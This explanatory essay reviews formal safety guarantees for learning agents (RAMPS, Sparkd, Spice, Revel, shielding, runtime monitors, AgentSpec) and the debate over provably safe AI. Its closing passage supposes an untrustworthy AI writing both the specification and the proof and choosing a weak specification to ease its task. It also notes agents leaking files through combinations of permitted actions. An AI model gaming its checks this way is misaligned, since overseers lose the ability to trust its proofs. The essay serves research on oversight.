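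The measured results are much better than one would expect from this bound. RAMPS with SAC averaged 11 violations on SafeHumanoid over a whole training run. The bound counts every error larger than ε as a violation, but such an error usually causes one only if the agent is close to the edge of the safe region and the error pushes it outwards. The case for RAMPS on long tasks therefore depends much more on its experiments than on its probability guarantee.

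### Always finding an action

Sparkd (*Safer Policies via Affine Representations using Koopman Dynamics*), another 2026 system by Ambadkar, Chudiwal and the same two colleagues, addresses the steps at which no plan passes the check. It combines a Koopman model with the weakest preconditions from Spice and adds slack variables, each of which lets a plan break one safety condition by some amount at a very high penalty. The optimisation problem then always has a solution.

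Suppose the car from the earlier example has no brakes and is travelling at 0.985. If it doesn't accelerate, its speed could be 0.995 after one step and 1.005 after two. No plan passes a two-step check, so Spice would switch to its backup controller. Sparkd gives the first condition a slack of 0 and the second a slack of 0.005, and chooses not to accelerate.

The guarantee becomes correspondingly weaker. If the first slack is zero, the next state is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee covers the whole horizon H only if every slack is zero, and then with probability at least (1 − δ)^H. If the first slack is positive, Sparkd can still compute an action but cannot certify it. For the pendulum, even a zero first slack shows only that the next angle is safe, which would be true for any torque. The one-step guarantee does not rule out states that are safe now but make a later violation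 unavoidable, though the penalty on later slacks still steers Sparkd away from them.

Ambadkar and colleagues write that Sparkd had the fewest violations on all five of their tasks, but in their table Spice had none on car-racing, while Sparkd averaged 0.5. They also report a 74% reduction in violations on SafeCheetah compared with the next best method, but the figures in the table, 96 against 271, give about 65%. On the pendulum, Sparkd's 87 violations are hardly distinguishable from the next best method's 91.

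The improvement on SafeHopper is clearer. Sparkd had 161 violations in 500,000 steps, or about one in every 3,100, while the next best method had 620. The RAMPS experiments give almost the same figures for the rival methods on this task, so the two sets of results can be roughly compared. In those experiments, Spice with a Koopman model but no slack variables had 459 violations, and RAMPS with a Koopman model and PPO, which Sparkd also uses, had 172. Slack variables may have helped on this task about as much as the more elaborate check in RAMPS, although they give a weaker guarantee.

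## What can such guarantees offer for the safety of advanced AI?

Anderson's systems keep simulated cars, pendulums and walking robots out of states that someone has marked unsafe. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are language models and the agents built on them, which act through text and software and can attempt almost any task. Other researchers have argued at length about whether formal proof could make such systems safe, but Anderson has said little about it.

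### What Anderson has said

The Revel paper ends with a broader impact statement, in which Anderson and colleagues say they hope verified learning will bring the benefits of reinforcement learning to robots and self-driving vehicles, where a failure can kill someone. They worry most that non-expert users will trust a proof whose model or specification is wrong.

In his thesis, Anderson presents Revel, Spice and MSSC as a spectrum in which each covers a wider range of systems than the one before but gives a weaker guarantee.

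Anderson takes no position in his papers, thesis or lecture slides on catastrophic risk from AI or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. On a separate subject, he told Ashcroft and Zotter-Barlow (2023), in *Reed Has No Official Policy on Generative AI in Admissions Essays*, that software could not reliably detect AI-generated text. RAMPS's first author, Tanmay Ambadkar, is more interested in alignment. In AIhub's *Extending the reward structure in reinforcement learning* (2026), Ambadkar hopes to explore whether neurosymbolic components can produce desired behaviour in large language models.

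### When the model is wrong

A safety proof applies to a real machine only if the model used in the proof describes that machine accurately. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) designed a learning agent that keeps checking whether its model is still accurate. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, paid for part of the work.

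The agent uses two monitors, both derived from a verified model. The controller monitor checks whether a proposed action is among those proved safe. The model monitor checks whether the latest change in the environment fits the model's equations. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for one second. The model predicts 12 metres per second, so a reading of 11 on a muddy road fails the model monitor's check.

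While the readings fit the model, the agent may choose only verified actions. Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent then stays safe, provided that the model describes the environment accurately. When a reading doesn't fit, the agent may try any action, because the list of safe actions came from a model that has turned out to be wrong. This check detects an error only after it has affected the car, which is too late if the first effect is a collision.

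Fulton and Platzer tried the method on a cruise control simulation. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policy from 12,848 starting states. The policy trained with the monitors never crashed, while one trained by ordinary learning crashed from 10,492 of them. They then gave the simulation a 5% chance of suddenly moving the cars two units closer together, which broke the model's assumptions, so the proof no longer applied. The policy trained with the monitors now crashed from five starting states, and the ordinary one from 10,561. Most of the safety remained, though this was a small fault in a toy problem.

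Anderson's main reply to the objection that models are never perfect is that a safety violation can have two causes. The model can be wrong, or the agent can take an action that is unsafe even according to the model. A formal check removes the second cause even when the model is imperfect, while purely statistical methods are exposed to both.

A rough model may also be much better than none. In Anderson's tests of MSSC on four tasks, nearly all the safety violations happened before the agent had built its first model. Only four happened afterwards, all in the cruise control task. MSSC uses neural networks where Spice uses a formal check, so this result is evidence for the value of models, not of proofs. But it fits what Anderson and colleagues suggest in the Spice paper: beginning with a cautious model written by experts and refining it as data come in.

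Anderson's agents have learned only in simulation. Lu, Gosain and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, applied a related method to a Turtlebot 2, a small wheeled robot. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the states from which a controller can still avoid danger under any disturbance the model allows. Their shield starts with an approximate model, estimates how far the real robot departs from it in ways that affect safety, and becomes more cautious to compensate. The robot learned with what Lu and colleagues call minimal human intervention, so people still had to step in occasionally. *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding* describes another shield that adapts by estimating hidden properties, such as a robot's mass or friction, while the robot is running.

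### When the agent cannot see clearly

Revel, Spice and RAMPS also assume that the agent's state is known. A real robot often has to infer its state from camera images, using a neural network that makes mistakes. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) isolated this problem in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* by assuming that the shield has an exact model of how the environment behaves but unreliable observations of its state.

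The method uses labelled data to estimate how often the network gives each reading in each true state, with a margin of error. The shield then tracks a range of probabilities for the true state. Suppose it gives a 40 to 60% chance that an aircraft is on the centre line of a taxiway, and the network then reports that the aircraft is on the line. The network gives this report 70 to 90% of the time when the aircraft is on the line, and 20 to 40% of the time when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the aircraft is on the line is then between 54 and 87%. Because the chance could be as low as 54%, the shield allows an action that is safe only on the line if it requires a 50% chance of safety, but not if it requires 60%.

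If every approved action is safe with probability at least β, and safe actions always keep the system in the safe region, the system has at least a β^H chance of staying safe for H steps. This guarantee holds only if the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges. With β = 0.95, the guaranteed chance of staying safe through a 20-step taxiing task is just 36%.

At the threshold that gave the fewest failures, the simulated aircraft left the safe region in 25.5% of runs and got stuck in another 21.5% because the shield blocked every action. With a simpler shield that used only the best estimate of each error rate, the aircraft left the safe region more often (35.5%) but got stuck less often (15.5%). The full calculation was practical for environments with 16 and 50 states, but not for those with 82 and 344.

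Better perception reduces this problem. In a pole-balancing task where each reading almost identified the true state, every shield that could run kept about 97 to 99% of runs safe at its best setting. But an agent that deals with people has to infer things no sensor measures directly, such as what they want or whether they have understood.

### Writing down what counts as harm

A specification can be incomplete even for a car. In Fulton and Platzer's experiment with an accurate model, the policy trained with the monitors never crashed, but it lost track of the car ahead from 12,375 of the 12,848 starting states. It still met its specification, which required only that the cars not collide. As Fulton and Platzer point out, a controller could satisfy that requirement by always increasing the distance between the cars.

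That omission made the car less useful. If a specification leaves out a kind of harm, the proof gives no protection against it. For a robot, an engineer can often describe the unsafe states with a few inequalities, such as a speed above 1 or a position inside a forbidden box. Deception and harmful advice have no agreed formal definition. Suppose a financial adviser truthfully tells a client that a fund rose in each of the last three years, but doesn't mention that it collapsed last week. A rule against false statements would allow this. To recognise the deception, one has to consider what the adviser knows and what the client will probably conclude.

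The best reply is that an agent can do a lot of its damage only through actions that are much easier to define, such as deleting files, transferring money or running code. *AgentSpec*, by Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun (2025), presents a small formal language for rules about such actions. Each rule specifies a triggering event, the conditions to check, and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. A rule for a banking agent might hold any transfer to an unfamiliar account until the user approves it.

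The checks take milliseconds. In Wang, Poskitt and Sun's tests, the rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by agents that run code and all the hazardous actions in tasks for robot agents. These results depend on someone thinking of the right rules. When the researchers had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules for the robot tasks, they caught about 71% of the hazards.

AgentSpec enforces rules much as the monitor in a shield does, but it has nothing like Revel's inductive invariant, so it doesn't prove that an agent that follows the rules will stay safe. For example, an agent might copy a private file into a folder and later publish the folder. If the rules permit each action separately, the file leaks unless someone has written a rule for the combination. Rules about actions also leave the adviser's misleading sentence unchecked.

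### A huge network in a huge environment

Modern AI networks are far too large to verify, but this does not rule out shielding, because a shield checks only the network's actions. A policy with a trillion parameters is no harder to shield than a small one if both propose the same kinds of action in the same environment.

Such guarantees are difficult to extend to general-purpose agents because of the environment they act in. The largest task RAMPS handled was controlling a single simulated humanoid, while a general-purpose agent's environment includes other software and everyone who reads what the agent writes.

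Revel's method shows why it is hard to include people in the model. Suppose the action is to email someone advice about a medicine. A complete model of the reader would have to include the possibility of misreading the dose. Because the monitor must allow for every possible outcome, it would block the email and almost any other useful message. If the model left out such mistakes, the monitor would allow the email, but the proof would depend on a false assumption about people. Assigning probabilities to the mistakes would allow a compromise, but someone would have to estimate how often readers make each kind, including in response to messages that nobody has sent before.

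Software is easier to model because a program's code determines what it does. Engineers can also make the environment smaller. For example, an agent that can only edit files in an isolated folder, with no network connection, has few ways to affect anything else. This helps only while the agent stays isolated, and a program it writes needs its own safety argument if someone runs that program elsewhere.

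### The case for proving more

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024), proposes extending this kind of argument to advanced AI. The proposal has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof people can audit. In Revel, these correspond to the worst-case model, the set of unsafe states and the abstract interpreter. ARIA, a British government research agency, launched the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme to develop such tools, with Dalrymple as programme director.

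A proof covers every case the model allows, not just those somebody tried in testing. This matters more as systems become more capable, because they may find actions that no tester imagined. The speaker in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling a drug without them is. But drug companies get their figures from clinical trials, which are closer to the measured error rates in RAMPS than to a proof, so the comparison supports requiring safety figures more than requiring formal verification.

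In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that strong guarantees about the physical world are out of reach because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even if they did, a prover would need accurate data about the world's initial state. Dickson adds that engineers have understood these limits for decades, and he finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed them.

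The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another FAR.AI talk, similarly argues that proposals requiring proofs about biology would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, as well as quantum chemistry far beyond the state of the art. Biologists don't even know what a large share of human RNA does.

Advocates of formal verification reply that its limited past use is weak evidence about the future. They argue that AI will make strong guarantees more valuable by bringing more powerful adversaries, and that it will bring better mathematical tools for producing those guarantees.

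Revel suggests another reply, that a safety model can leave out most of the science. Reliable limits on how fast two cars can brake and accelerate are enough to keep one from hitting the other, without any chemistry of the tyres. The proof covers everything within those limits. This works because a collision depends on a few measurable quantities. Nobody has a comparably short list for whether a new molecule is poisonous or a new virus contagious, so Dickson's objection is much stronger for those harms. What can be proved safe therefore depends on the kind of harm, and the clearest candidates are narrow physical systems and software.

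### What if AI writes the proofs?

Formal proofs have traditionally taken a lot of skilled work, and AI can now do much of it. A small, trusted program can check each step, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an untrustworthy AI wrote the proof. An AI could propose an inductive invariant or a better backup policy, and the checker would reject the proposal if its proof failed.

*Provably Safe AI* describes a more ambitious use. Researchers trained a neural network to add numbers, and an automated method then analysed the network and wrote the algorithm it had learned in Python. They translated this code into Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, and proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. Revel's projection step, by contrast, imitates a network's behaviour without examining its internals. The speaker calls the addition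 network a toy example. A language model's skill at conversation may not reduce to a short program, and no formula defines a correct conversation, so a proof would have no specification to check against.

AI-written proofs help most with scale, particularly for software. If proofs become easy to produce, developers can verify much more of the code that an agent runs or depends on. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to build verified software, but doesn't think it replaces AI safety work. Developers who built only verified software would fall behind those who built generally capable AI, so somebody would still have to make the general systems safe.

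Proofs do much less for the other two difficulties. An AI could draft a more detailed model of a heater, but only measurements can show whether the real heater stays within the model's limits. It could also draft a specification, but a proof checker can't verify that the formula matches what people wanted. If the same AI writes both the specification and the proof, it can make its task easier by choosing a weak specification. For example, the checker would accept a valid proof that a cruise controller never hits the car ahead, even if the controller avoids a collision only by falling further and further behind.
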